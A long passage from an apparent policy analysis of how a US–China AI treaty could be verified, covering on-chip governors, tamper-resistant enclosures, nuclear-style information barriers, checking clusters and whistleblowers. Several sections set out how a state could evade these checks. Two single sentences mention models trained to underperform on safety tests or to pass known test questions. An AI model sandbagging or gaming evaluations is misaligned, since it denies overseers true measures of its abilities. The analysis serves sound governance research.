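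To enforce a limit on training, for example, each guarantee processor counts the operations behind every intermediate result and attaches a signed receipt when the result moves to another chip. If three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP to a model, their processors can add up the receipts and certify that the model took less than 10^26 FLOP. The verifier does not learn the exact total or see the data or code.

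That proves something about one model. To show that there was no forbidden run, the owner must have receipts that account for the data centre's whole capacity, including idle time. If they cover only 90% of it, the other 10% could have gone into a secret model. The owner might also bring in forbidden computing from elsewhere, disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues consider this an open problem, though probably a solvable one.

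The consequences of a failed check depend on how the parties configure the device. If it only verifies, the owner cannot produce the certificate, and other governments decide how to respond. If it also enforces rules, the guarantee processor blocks the work. An owner could also lock its chips into a rule for a fixed period and prove to others that it had done so.

Each device would hold its own secret key for signing certificates. The power to change the rules could belong to the owner, or to a group of states that had to approve every change jointly. Petrie and colleagues suggest that devices could require a firmware update every three months or so and stop the AI chip if the update did not arrive. A FlexHEG set up this way would, in effect, include an operating licence.

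Because the processor can run new programs, the same device could enforce many different rules. It could require safety tests during training and halt a run if the model scored too high on a dangerous ability. It could also encrypt the finished weights so that only approved devices could run the model, which can't be achieved by counting chips.

A chip could not detect what a computation is for. A model that searches software for security flaws does the same computation whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Safety tests have a similar weakness, because a developer might train a model to do badly on them.

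Dalrymple had imagined devices so trustworthy that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. Petrie and colleagues dropped this part of the vision because they concluded that nobody could justify that much trust in a new technology. Early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations, so FlexHEG would not remove the need to count chips.

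### What has anyone built?

Several parts of such a system exist. In a November 2023 demonstration, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security, a start-up, used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model (Wired, 2024). Mithril and another company, EQTY Lab, have since worked on signed records of how a developer trained a model. Other developers have used existing security hardware to test a model while hiding the model from the tester and the test from the model's owner. A FlexHEG prototype takes detailed measurements of a chip's power use from outside the chip, according to Petrie and Aarne.

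These demonstrations show that the cryptography works on ordinary equipment, but they provide little evidence that the equipment would resist its owner. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called FlexHEGs conceptual and recommended pursuing licences and fixed sets in parallel. Baker and colleagues also found that many verification technologies still needed to be built or stress-tested, and they expect that on-chip methods could be circumvented until that work makes substantial progress. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. With 2027 a few weeks away, nobody is publicly known to have built a complete device or given one to a hostile laboratory for testing.

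Money is part of the reason. A later CNAS paper (2024) called for direct government funding and for export rules that would reward the companies doing the work by exempting chips with an agreed set of security features from new restrictions. The exemption would give Nvidia a commercial motive to do research that its customers have little reason to request.

### When the owner is the attacker

Ordinary chip security protects an owner from outsiders. A phone's lock is meant to stop a thief, and the protected area in a cloud company's processor is meant to keep one customer's data from everyone else. When a chip enforces a limit against its owner, the owner is the potential attacker. A government can buy thousands of identical chips, ruin some of them in its laboratories, and keep trying for years with nobody watching. CNAS notes that manufacturers do not typically design commercial versions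 of these features to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Researchers have also published significant security failures in the confidential-computing hardware that several of these designs would rely on.

The first defence is secure boot. When the chip starts, it checks its firmware and runs it only if the manufacturer has signed it. A related feature stops the owner from reinstalling an older version with a known flaw. Secure boot works well against attacks over a network, but physical attacks can defeat it on some devices.

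Secret keys need protection too, since anyone who extracts a device's key can sign false certificates in its name. Some designs avoid storing the key permanently by deriving it from tiny physical irregularities each time the device uses it. Those irregularities could be in the enclosure, so that opening the enclosure would destroy the key. The key still exists briefly during each use, and designers have to protect it then.

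The last barrier is the enclosure, which can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure uses seals and cameras, much like those nuclear inspectors already rely on, to leave a trace that an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts automatically. Its walls might contain a mesh of fine wires and a battery-powered circuit that constantly measures the mesh and wipes the keys if anything changes. It could also destroy the chip, perhaps by altering thousands of tiny components that the chip needs to function.

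Seals and inspection visits may be enough to deter a state that wants to cheat while appearing to comply, because they could produce evidence against it. They would not deter a state that has decided to abandon the treaty openly. Only a device that disables itself would slow that state down, so enforcement needs much better hardware than verification does.

Nobody outside a few governments knows how secure the best enclosures are. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices on sale held the highest rating under the main American standard for cryptographic modules. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though someone had broken an older IBM model. The manufacturers disclose very little about how the devices work. Petrie and Aarne judge that a nation-state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they found it hard to estimate the cost of defeating each additional one.

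The effort needed to tamper with each device may matter more than whether tampering is possible at all. If opening each enclosure takes a skilled team a week, opening 100,000 would be a vast project and hard to hide. Inspections would make it harder still, because if the owner altered 1% of the devices, about 300 random checks would probably find at least one, provided that inspectors could recognise the damage. A firmware flaw is much more dangerous, because an owner who found one could use it on every device without opening any.

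Enclosures for AI chips also face practical problems that a bank's security module doesn't. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the walls without giving a tool a way in. And chips fail. Suppose 3% of chips break each year and a sealed rack holds 72. The chance that at least one breaks within a year is

1 − 0.97^72 ≈ 89%

When parts in a sealed rack fail, either technicians open it, which gives the owner a routine excuse for broken seals, or the rack carries spares and stays shut. Smaller enclosures avoid this problem but need a separate design for each type of chip. False alarms would also cost the owner money. If a self-destruct mechanism wrongly destroyed one chip in a thousand each year, the owner of 10,000 H100s, at about $25,000 each, would lose about $250,000 annually. A large company could absorb that, but it might worry more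 about a faulty batch of sensors destroying a thousand chips at once, a loss of about $25 million.

### Chips already in service

Most of the millions of chips that companies have already installed lack these functions. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding them.

| Where the function would go | How soon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the server's main processor | Soonest; some of it already exists | Can document what the chips did, but cannot stop the owner from running other software |
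| New firmware on existing chips | Perhaps a year, with the manufacturer's help | Relies on whatever physical security the chip already has |
| A separate device added to the server | Sooner than a new chip | Easier for the owner to disconnect or deceive |
| Circuits in new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years before older chips stop mattering at the frontier | Does nothing for chips already sold |

The last estimate allows one to four years to add the function to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to overtake the old ones. If manufacturers started now, the whole process would finish between 2030 and 2034. CNAS similarly estimated that the engineering alone would take 18 months to four years. A treaty that restricted the production of new chips would lengthen the wait.

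An added device may therefore be the most realistic route for an early agreement. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which handles traffic between servers. Amazon already fits its own cards to Nvidia's servers, so the swap is possible, and the card might also be able to read the chip's memory. But the big cloud companies have built systems around their existing cards, so switching would be expensive. A country could also keep some old chips out of the programme. Baker and colleagues conclude that states may have to replace chips they cannot secure.

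### Who would trust the supervisor?

Both sides would have to trust a device that enforced limits on them. Beijing might suspect that an American guarantee processor contained a backdoor, as it has already alleged about one of Nvidia's chips. It would have equal reason to suspect that the devices in American data centres secretly let their owners ignore the rules. Publishing the design would not resolve either suspicion by itself, because the factory might have made something else.

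Petrie and colleagues propose that experts from each side review the design, then take apart randomly chosen devices to check that they match it. A guarantee processor is small and simple, so auditing one is far more feasible than auditing a whole GPU. The parties could also put three processors from different manufacturers in each device and use the majority result. A single compromised processor could not then falsify a certificate, although adding suppliers raises the chance that one of them will try to sabotage the chip. Joint manufacture would give both sides more assurance, if the two governments could agree on how to run the factory.

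Buyers may switch to foreign chips. CSIS argues that the more people associate American chips with built-in enforcement, the more opportunity foreign competitors will have. In 2024, CNAS noted that a small number of allied countries controlled the supply chain for the most advanced chips. That was a reasonable answer to the concern, but Huawei's growth has weakened it in China's case. A treaty would change the problem because Chinese chips would need the function too, though China would have to build it.

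### Who could switch off whose computers?

Whoever can refuse a licence can shut down a data centre. In a crisis, a government might be tempted to stop a rival's hospitals and banks along with its AI laboratories. Anyone who stole the signing key could license forbidden work, and an attack that disabled the licensing office could stop chips worldwide once their licences ran out.

Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse". Like Baker and colleagues, they propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. This works well when approval is needed to switch chips off. Shared control is much more awkward with expiring licences, because the chips stop unless somebody approves their continued operation. If every licence needed signatures from Washington and Beijing, either government could shut down the other's data centres by declining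 to sign. If one signature were enough, each could license its own violations. Requiring three signatures out of five would avoid both problems, but the two rivals would have to find three other parties that they both trusted with their economies.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device whose licence or rules had expired could fall back on a simple, restrictive set of rules instead of stopping, which would be less disruptive. For instance, chips might keep working in small clusters, so that most ordinary services could continue but large training runs would be impossible. The self-destruct response to tampering would also be entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so nobody could trigger it remotely.

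The safest option is to leave enforcement out. Devices that only verify don't let a foreign government shut the chips off, and a country that breaks the rules faces whatever response the others choose. For two nuclear powers, verification alone is probably the only version worth discussing at first, because neither is likely to give the other a veto over its computers. A broken enclosure would also do less damage, because the owner would gain a false certificate rather than unrestricted use of the chips.

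The debate in Washington is about export licences. Representative Bill Foster's plan for operating licences needs a separate bill, because an expired operating licence would act as a kill switch, and the Chip Security Act cannot be read as requiring one, according to the CAIS Action Fund.

His bill will have to settle who signs the licences, how long they last, and what a customer can do if a renewal is wrongly refused. Smuggling would be a fair first test, because smugglers rarely have laboratories for tampering with chips, and a stolen chip that stops working after 30 days is worth much less to them. CNAS suggested starting with a firmware licence on chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion, and offering a public prize to anyone who found a weakness. A treaty partner would want control to be mutual, but a law of this kind would let Washington control chips abroad without giving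 anyone abroad control over chips in the United States.

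## Can inspectors check without learning secrets?

An inspector who wants to repeat part of a training run needs the run's weights, code and data. If the host hands them over, the inspector's government has the model, and it may also learn what the host's army or intelligence services use AI for. The inspector, meanwhile, worries that equipment in the host's building will report whatever the host wants. Foreign equipment eases that worry but makes the host's worse, because a device that can read the weights might also be used to steal them.

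Arms controllers use "authentication" for the inspector's confidence that an inspection device works as described, and "certification" for the host's confidence that the device is safe and leaks nothing. They have worked on both for decades because a nuclear warhead's radiation reveals part of its design.

### Measuring a warhead without seeing the measurement

In 1989 American scientists pointed a gamma-ray detector at a cruise-missile warhead on the Soviet ship *Slava*. The readings showed that the warhead contained plutonium, but they also held clues to how it was built. An information barrier is meant to let an inspector confirm that a warhead contains plutonium without learning about its design. The detector sits in a closed cabinet with a simple computer, which compares the readings with an agreed standard, turns on a green or red light, and erases the readings.

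The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. Their tests checked a few simple things, such as whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. A lump of plutonium that was never in a warhead could still pass.

The template method is harder to fool. The device measures a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, stores its radiation signature behind the barrier, and compares the signature of every later object with it. But the stored signature is secret, so the two sides have to keep it where neither can access or alter it alone. The inspector also needs a reason to believe the first warhead was real. One option is to pick it at random from missiles on duty, since a state is unlikely to arm those with fakes.

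Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed never recording the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their version, neutrons pass through the warhead into a set of detectors. The detectors count neutrons by forming bubbles in a gel, so they have no electronics that could be rigged. The host secretly loads each detector with bubbles beforehand, so that a genuine warhead brings every detector to the same agreed total.

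Suppose, using invented numbers, that a genuine warhead adds 400 bubbles to one detector and the agreed total is 1,000. The host loads 600 bubbles in advance. If the warhead is real, the inspector reads 1,000 on that detector and all the others, as he already knew he would. A fake that adds only 300 brings the total to 900.

A cheating host could load 700 for the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with the reference warhead and which with the object under test. If the sets differ, the wrong pairing gives totals of 1,100 and 900. The host has a one-in-two chance of getting away with it in each round, and less than a one-in-a-thousand chance over ten rounds. Neutron counts also vary by chance, so the host's preloads have to vary in the same way, or the scatter in the totals would reveal something about the warhead.

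The 2014 paper tested the idea in computer simulations, and a later experiment used arrangements of metal cubes instead of warheads. The protocol still needs a genuine reference warhead, and somebody has to check the detectors.

Britain and Norway tested inspections in a mock nuclear weapon dismantlement in Norway in 2009. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed country, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. They also designed an information barrier together. Working on the design together helped each side understand the device, but it could not prove that the device used in an inspection matched the design, so authentication remained an open problem.

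The difficulty is deciding who keeps the measuring device. A host will not let a device leave after it has measured a warhead, because it might carry data out, and an inspector has little reason to trust a device that the host has kept overnight. A partial remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle.

### Equipment that both sides can trust

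This remedy works poorly for advanced AI chips. Harack and colleagues point out that such a chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to examine them all without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that the chip an inspector took apart was identical to the one still in the rack.

The equipment that monitors the chips can be much simpler than the chips. A power sensor or network recorder doesn't need the newest circuits, so the two sides could build it from older, larger circuits that are easier to examine, or make it together in an older factory. Like Petrie and colleagues, Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the design and tear down a random sample. The host would also scan every device and watch manufacture and assembly.

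Dismantling a random sample of devices is more likely to expose sabotage when the saboteur has to alter many of them. If 10% of the devices have been altered, dismantling 30 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one. If one in a thousand has been altered, the chance is 3%. Harack and colleagues therefore think that random examination helps when an attack requires many altered devices and is little use when one is enough.

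That probably makes it better protection for the inspector than for the host, because one false power sensor hides a few chips at most, while one bugged recorder in the right place might leak a model. So the host also has to control every cable and signal that leaves the building.

Harack and colleagues suggest another arrangement in which, as with the gateway described earlier, neither side has to trust the other's recorder. Each side's recorder hashes the same traffic, but only the host's keeps a copy of the data. If the hashes differ, everyone gets an alarm, and a third recorder from another country could help settle who is at fault.

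### A checking cluster inside the host's fence

Repeating AI work takes AI chips, so a simple device is not enough. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small groups of computers used only for checking. The inspecting side supplies, secures and operates the chips. The host controls the room around them: it blocks radio signals, supervises the operators and their screens, checks that nobody walks out with a storage device, and limits how much data can leave. Each side controls the part that protects it. If the cluster stands on the host's site, the weights never have to leave the host's territory.

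Harack and colleagues would rather put the cluster in a neutral country, with both sides guarding it. They note that a host state can always seize a building on its own soil and decides which people and equipment get in. The inspector also has secrets to protect there, because it uses private questions to test models. Either side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers if somebody attacked the site.

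Two nuclear powers would probably find it easier at first to accept a cluster at the host's own site, because an inspector can replace stolen test questions but a host can't undo the theft of its model weights. The drawbacks are that the inspector has to guard the cluster in a rival's territory and that every country under inspection needs its own cluster.

Chipmakers already sell a feature called confidential computing, which is supposed to let two parties run a program on each other's data while seeing only the result. It would be more convenient than guards and a shielded room, but it seems better to use it in addition to them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that it would withstand all state-level attacks, and Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the version on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Baker and colleagues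 cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind.

Recomputation works best on matching hardware, so an American inspector checking a Chinese data centre might need Huawei's chips. Those chips might contain a hidden function that makes a false record appear correct. Baker and colleagues suggest pairing them with processors and network equipment from suppliers the inspector trusts, and having the host translate some of its code to run on the inspector's hardware. The inspector could also imitate the suspect chip in software, but one person Baker and colleagues interviewed warned that this costs about 10,000 times as much, so it is practical only for very small samples.

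### One check, from commitment to verdict

Suppose the host of the hall with 10,000 H200s has declared that it uses the chips only to answer customers' questions. Both sides have inspected the building and installed recorders, and a checking cluster stands in a shielded room next door. A check could then run as follows.

| Step | What happens | What the host sees | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
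| Commitment | Recorders hash each block of code, data and output; the host stores the originals | Everything | Hashes only |
| Declaration | The host records what work each block belongs to and hashes that record too | Everything | Another hash |
| Challenge | The inspector picks 300 blocks at random | Which blocks | Which blocks |
| Opening | The host loads those blocks into the cluster, which hashes them again | Its own data and whether the hashes match | Whether the hashes match |
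| Test | The cluster repeats the work and applies the treaty's rule | The agreed program, but not the inspector's secret test questions | That the program is running |
| Verdict | The cluster sends out "pass" or "fail" and erases the data | The verdict | The verdict |

The hash has to come before the inspector names the 300 blocks to open, because it fixes the content of every block. If the inspector named them first, the host could correct those blocks and leave the rest falsified. As in the earlier sampling example, 300 checks would probably catch a host that had falsified 1% of the blocks.

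A hash does not reveal a large file, but someone could work out a short or predictable one by hashing every likely version and looking for a match. Adding a long random number to each block before hashing prevents this.

The host may also say it has lost the data. Baker and colleagues suggest presuming a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. But disks fail, so a workable agreement would have to allow a small share of missing blocks and treat anything above that share as suspicious.

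Even if the cluster reported on each of the 300 blocks separately, only 300 bits would leave the room, while a one-terabyte model contains eight trillion. But even a single well-chosen yes or no could reveal whether a model had learned from data about a particular weapon. So the host will want to read the test before it runs, while the inspector will want to hide at least the questions, because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. Harack and colleagues propose that both sides review the program while the questions stay hidden, and that other programs check that the hidden material does what the inspector claims. They concede that such checks may never be perfect.

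A "fail" result doesn't show why the check failed, which is awkward if the cause is a software fault. Harack and colleagues consider sending human assessors to examine the data inside the facility and report one bit for each judgment. The assessors would remember what they saw, so the paper also discusses barring them from working for any state or major AI company for some years, or even isolating them for years, which Harack and colleagues think unworkable in most cases. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of using AI agents as auditors, since the agents' memory can be erased, but it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

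Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs could in principle replace the guarded room, but Harack and colleagues find that the proofs would take an enormous amount of computing and doubt that they can answer every question a treaty would raise. The AI proposals therefore resemble the older information barrier more than Glaser, Barak and Goldston's protocol, because the secret enters a machine that both sides have to trust. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the open tasks.

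### Why add people?

A state that finds a flaw in the recorders might defeat every check that depends on them. An engineer could still report a violation, which is why Baker and colleagues treat interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence as separate layers of verification. People might also expose the tampering itself. An interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design leaves a paper trail and needs several layers of approval.

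A large AI project has many possible witnesses. Developers publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people knew of a violation and each independently had a 1% chance of revealing it, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one would. If a government instead used 30 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.1% chance of talking, the chance of a leak would fall to about 3%. As AI takes over more of the engineering, it becomes easier to run a project with the smaller team.

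Whistleblowing is especially hard to organise in a state that punishes disclosure. American and Chinese law both allow the death penalty for some forms of espionage, so a treaty would have to exempt reports to inspectors, and staff would have to trust the exemption. They would also need a way to report without standing out. Baker and colleagues propose regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors. Attending would not look suspicious if everyone had to do it. Employees could also confidentially read some of their employer's declarations, so they would know if one was false.

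Harack and colleagues describe a stronger version in which staff travel one at a time to a neutral country, where they could stay permanently with their families if they had something to report. Alternatively, a large group could answer questions over many days through a system that releases only the combined result. That protects individuals better, but inspectors can't ask follow-up questions about an anonymous result. A result that suggested a violation would better justify a challenge inspection than an accusation.

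They are still pessimistic about these schemes. The host can leave the real witnesses off the list, pick loyal staff, or threaten relatives at home. They conclude that whistleblowing can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research in open societies, but not with armies or secret government projects. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, though they also call the effectiveness of whistleblowing unclear. The more pessimistic view better fits the hardest case, a government that breaks a treaty on purpose, because that government would presumably choose people it trusts not to talk to inspectors.

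Interviews require less courage, since an employee may reveal something by mistake or contradict a colleague. The host will want to restrict the questions to an agreed list, which would let staff rehearse their answers. Baker and colleagues say that better lie detectors would help but don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

Resident inspectors, who stay at a site for months, can watch repairs to sealed equipment and notice things no sensor covers, such as an unexpected delivery or a new cable. Harack and colleagues think an inspector walking through a data centre would learn little beyond the layout, hardware and connections they came to check, if the host keeps weapons and other sensitive equipment elsewhere. The host would still send escorts, as in nuclear arms control, and might try to bribe or recruit the inspectors. Residents could not examine millions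 of chips themselves, so they would supplement the technical checks rather than replace them.

Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the host country's permission, so the host has less control over them than over any other layer of verification. But a government that learns of a violation from a spy often cannot show its evidence without exposing the spy.

### The secrets that remain

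Even a perfect verdict keeps only the content of the work secret. The inspector still learns how many chips there are, where they are, and something about how busy they are. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that location or computing capacity alone could reveal other strategic information. An army that depends on AI would not want its rival to have a list of its data centres, because the rival could use it to choose targets.

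Activity is probably the easiest of these to hide. If hashes arrive faster when the chips are busy, an inspector could notice a surge of work before a military operation, so the recorders should send hashes at a steady rate or in delayed batches. Harack and colleagues note that power readings taken 1,000 times a second from one GPU can leak the data it is processing, even with confidential computing. A meter that reads a whole site's power twice a second would reveal far less, and such readings were enough to detect training in Kimpson, Baker and Graham's simulation.

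Harack and colleagues suggest putting chips and monitoring equipment in a shipping container to hide their location. Inspectors would check the container before the host moved it to a secret place. The equipment would keep reporting through the host's network, which would disguise where the signals came from. If contact stopped, the host would have to bring the container back for inspection. A rival might still find the container by causing an electromagnetic pulse or a small tremor and noting when the container's sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would make that harder. The scheme also gives up timed location checks, so inspectors would depend entirely on the seals and keys.

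A host could also commit to its secrets now and reveal them gradually. It would hand over hashes of a full list of its sites, then reveal individual entries later, when the inspector challenged them. The delay could shrink as the two sides gained confidence. However, the inspector cannot check an entry until the host reveals it, so the entry may be false, and a state could do a great deal in the meantime.

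Companies could also submit confidential inventories of their hardware to a central body, much as states report their nuclear material. Krawec (2026) considers this idea in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* and rates it as hardly feasible for now because no body has the power to demand such inventories. A body that held them would also be an obvious target for spies.

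If a treaty limits the total, none of these methods can hide that total from a treaty partner. How much a host loses by revealing it depends on what its rival already knows. Epoch AI has already published an estimate for Huawei's Horinger site, so Beijing would reveal little by confirming that number to an inspector. A host would lose more by revealing small, mobile or military sites that its rival has not found, which are also where a cheating country would put forbidden chips.

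Negotiators could exempt a limited number of military chips from inspection, though the size of the exemption would give some idea of how much computing power the armed forces use. The exemption would also have to stay well below the ceiling of 80,000 H100s calculated earlier for hidden stocks, or it would cover enough chips for the training run that the treaty is meant to prevent.

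## How soon could a complete system work?

A treaty needs verification methods that work together as a complete system. Baker and colleagues list four things a verifier would have to establish: the host used its chips as declared, those uses obeyed the rules, the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and no large undeclared data centres exist. A cheating state will pick whichever check it is most likely to beat. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the verifier would catch 95% of false declarations, 95% of forbidden uses, 90% of undeclared work in known buildings and 20% of hidden data centres. The state would then hide a data centre, and the verifier would have a 20% chance of catching it.

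Three long studies of whether governments could build a complete system reach verdicts that sound very different. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart called verification of many agreements "likely feasible, even if it is needed very soon". In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. The same month, Baker and colleagues expected a determined state to get round the technical methods until researchers had made substantial progress.

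### What each study assumes

Scher and Thiergart imagine the United States and China checking each other's compliance at a time when governments play a major role in AI development. They assume that the violator is a leading state that possesses the chips and will spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. They want verification to make violations far harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long. They also assume that governments care about AI risk as much as the United States cared about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their time estimates. Most of the methods they describe would still need years of research.

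Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, and could share AI chips or knowledge of AI risks if the giver accepted some danger of misuse. Rules on data-centre computing are harder to verify, and the researchers rate a system for detecting AI emergencies only a "maybe" even after five years. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify throughout. These judgments rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The researchers assume that algorithms improve fast, that training is scattered, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover.

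Baker and colleagues consider rules on the models, data and code behind any AI work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. They interviewed 18 experts and propose six layers of verification, each meant to answer all four questions in some way:

- security features inside the chips;
- taps on the network between chips;
- sensors for power and other physical signals;
- whistleblower programmes;
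- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but those answers are still far from tested devices. The layers that rely on people need little new technology, though the researchers say it is unclear how effective these layers would be. For the other three layers, they list unsolved problems, including how to check that a finished chip matches its design and how to work out from network traffic what a cluster actually ran.

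The three studies' agreement that verification is possible in principle is weaker evidence than it looks, because their contributors overlap too much for the studies to count as independent. Scher is also one of Harack's co-authors, and Miles Brundage worked on both 2025 reports. Scher and Thiergart thank Harack and Baker for their comments.

### Inspectors instead of hardware

Much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about how much a host would let inspectors see. Scher and Thiergart say that greater access can often replace missing technology. At the hall of 10,000 H200s, inspectors could count the chips, install cameras, limit the connections between groups of chips and, if necessary, read the code. None of this requires a new chip, but the host government would have to be willing to let foreigners read its code, which Scher and Thiergart think could be as sensitive as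 the location of nuclear weapons.

Baker and colleagues, by contrast, require methods that protect models, data and code from theft, so they rely on equipment that can examine secrets without revealing them. Harack and colleagues go further and require a system that even military users would accept. That rules out the quickest solutions, so it is reasonable to conclude that the technology is not ready today, even though Scher and Thiergart consider the same technology usable soon.

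Scher and Thiergart also describe a compromise. The host runs its permitted work on harmless data while an inspector reads the code and a monitor like Kimpson's learns to recognize that work. The inspector asks to see the code again only if the measurements change. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under two years, but the inspector would have to be sure that the host had shown the real code.

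If a crisis came before any of this was ready, the host could switch the chips off. Inspectors could confirm a shutdown from the building's power supply, and Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take less than a year to arrange. A shutdown would stop every useful service running on those chips. Governments can make inspections and shutdowns easier by keeping AI chips away from military sites and from computers that do other essential work. Separating them would take one to two years, so it makes sense to start before anyone signs a treaty.

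### What exists now

The March 2026 *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published Scher and Thiergart's report, says that inspectors could start work almost immediately, but it still treats secure chips and trusted checking facilities as research goals. MIRI has a strong reason to want verification to work, because it believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. This makes its admission that the hardware is not ready more persuasive.

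In the table, "in use" means somebody uses the method for some purpose, "prototype" means somebody has tested it on real equipment or models, and "on paper" includes designs tested only in simulation. The times are Scher and Thiergart's estimates unless the table names someone else.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Evidence | Time until a treaty could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Epoch AI used them to size Huawei's Horinger site | Under 1 year |
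| Rewards for whistleblowers | In use | The American securities regulator pays them, according to Wasil and colleagues | Under 1 year |
| Cameras and monitored exits | In use | Data centres already have security cameras, according to Baker and colleagues | Under 2 years |
| Timed location checks | In use | Nvidia's tool covers over 100,000 chips, according to CBS News | 2–4 years |
| Confidential computing | In use | Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot, according to Baker and colleagues | 1–4 years |
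| Power sensors | Prototype | Kimpson tested one on a single H200 | 1–3 years |
| Repeating recorded AI work | Prototype | Rinberg and colleagues tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters | 1–5 years |
| Slow links between groups of chips | On paper | Scher and Thiergart propose using existing network equipment | Under 1 year |
| Recorders for all network traffic | On paper | Cankaya and colleagues simulated one in software | Several months at best, according to Harack and colleagues |
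| Checking cluster trusted by both sides | On paper | Baker and colleagues list it as an open task | Possibly years of joint work |
| Supervising processor in a sealed enclosure | On paper | Petrie and Aarne report a prototype of one part only | 2–5 years |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | On paper | MIRI says a determined state might still train on today's specialised chips | 1–4 years |

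Whether a method is in use today is a poor guide to how soon a treaty could rely on it. Nvidia's location tool is already running, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that location checks would take two to four years to be ready, because a state might extract a chip's secret key. They estimate less than a year for slow links because inspectors can look at the cables, even though nobody is known to have tried slow links for this purpose.

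The shortest estimate for a device comes from Harack and colleagues, who say that equipment outside the chip might take only months to design, build and deploy. They add that many questions remain about the difficulty, cost and time of recording traffic on a large scale. A few months may be realistic for the first data centres, but probably not for a whole country.

Baker and colleagues called for research funding, pilot programmes and red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its faults. The British pilot, which used confidential computing to run safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic, predates their report. The 2026 experiments described earlier provided some of the research on power measurements, but only on a small scale and against disguises the researchers chose themselves.

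### Why money would not remove the wait

None of the three studies' summaries gives a total budget. The research may be fairly cheap. Scher and Thiergart think many of the missing technologies would each take fewer than 200 experts about a year. At an illustrative $500,000 per expert per year, developing each one would cost less than $100 million. Deployment could take thousands more people.

Replacing insecure chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, the 20.2 million AI chips counted in *How to Catch a GPU* would cost about $600 billion. The second figure is only a rough illustration, since those chips vary widely in price and not all would need replacing.

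Even a government that could pay for replacement chips would have to wait for them to be made. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so making 4 million replacements at that rate would have taken two years or more. Scher and Thiergart allow two to five years for more secure chips to be designed and become a large share of the world's stock. Petrie and Aarne's longer estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years seems more realistic for governments that are not treating AI as an emergency.

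Adding a separate device beside each existing chip would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimate a lead time of one to three years, so governments that started in January 2027 could have such devices between 2028 and 2030. Installers would first have to find the chips and get physical access to them. Precise power measurements might also require a sensor for every chip. Using one sensor per rack would require far less manufacturing but make it easier to hide computing work.

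Hostile testing takes time because attackers need a finished device, and designers must revise it if the attackers find a serious flaw. The record so far is discouraging. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. One expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they obtained. Petrie and Aarne, however, found that nobody had publicly broken the four top-rated modules on sale. These two claims are hard to reconcile unless few outsiders had been able to test those four.

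Larger rewards for finding flaws would attract more testers. Baker and colleagues found that companies rarely offered more than $100,000 for a critical hardware flaw, and that Nvidia had no reward programme. A state prepared to spend billions on cheating would search for flaws much more persistently. Publishing designs would also help, because outside laboratories find open hardware easier to study. Software updates can't repair a flaw in a chip's permanent memory, so testing has to come before mass production. Governments that skip testing to save a year may end up with millions of devices they can't trust.

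The two sides must also vet and agree on the equipment. Scher and Thiergart found little precedent for rivals trusting the same fast processor. Joint work on information barriers for warheads lasted six years, and a cluster that repeats AI training is far more complicated than such a barrier. Engineers could start on a joint design before a treaty exists, but only if their governments let them work together.

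### Could AI defeat the devices?

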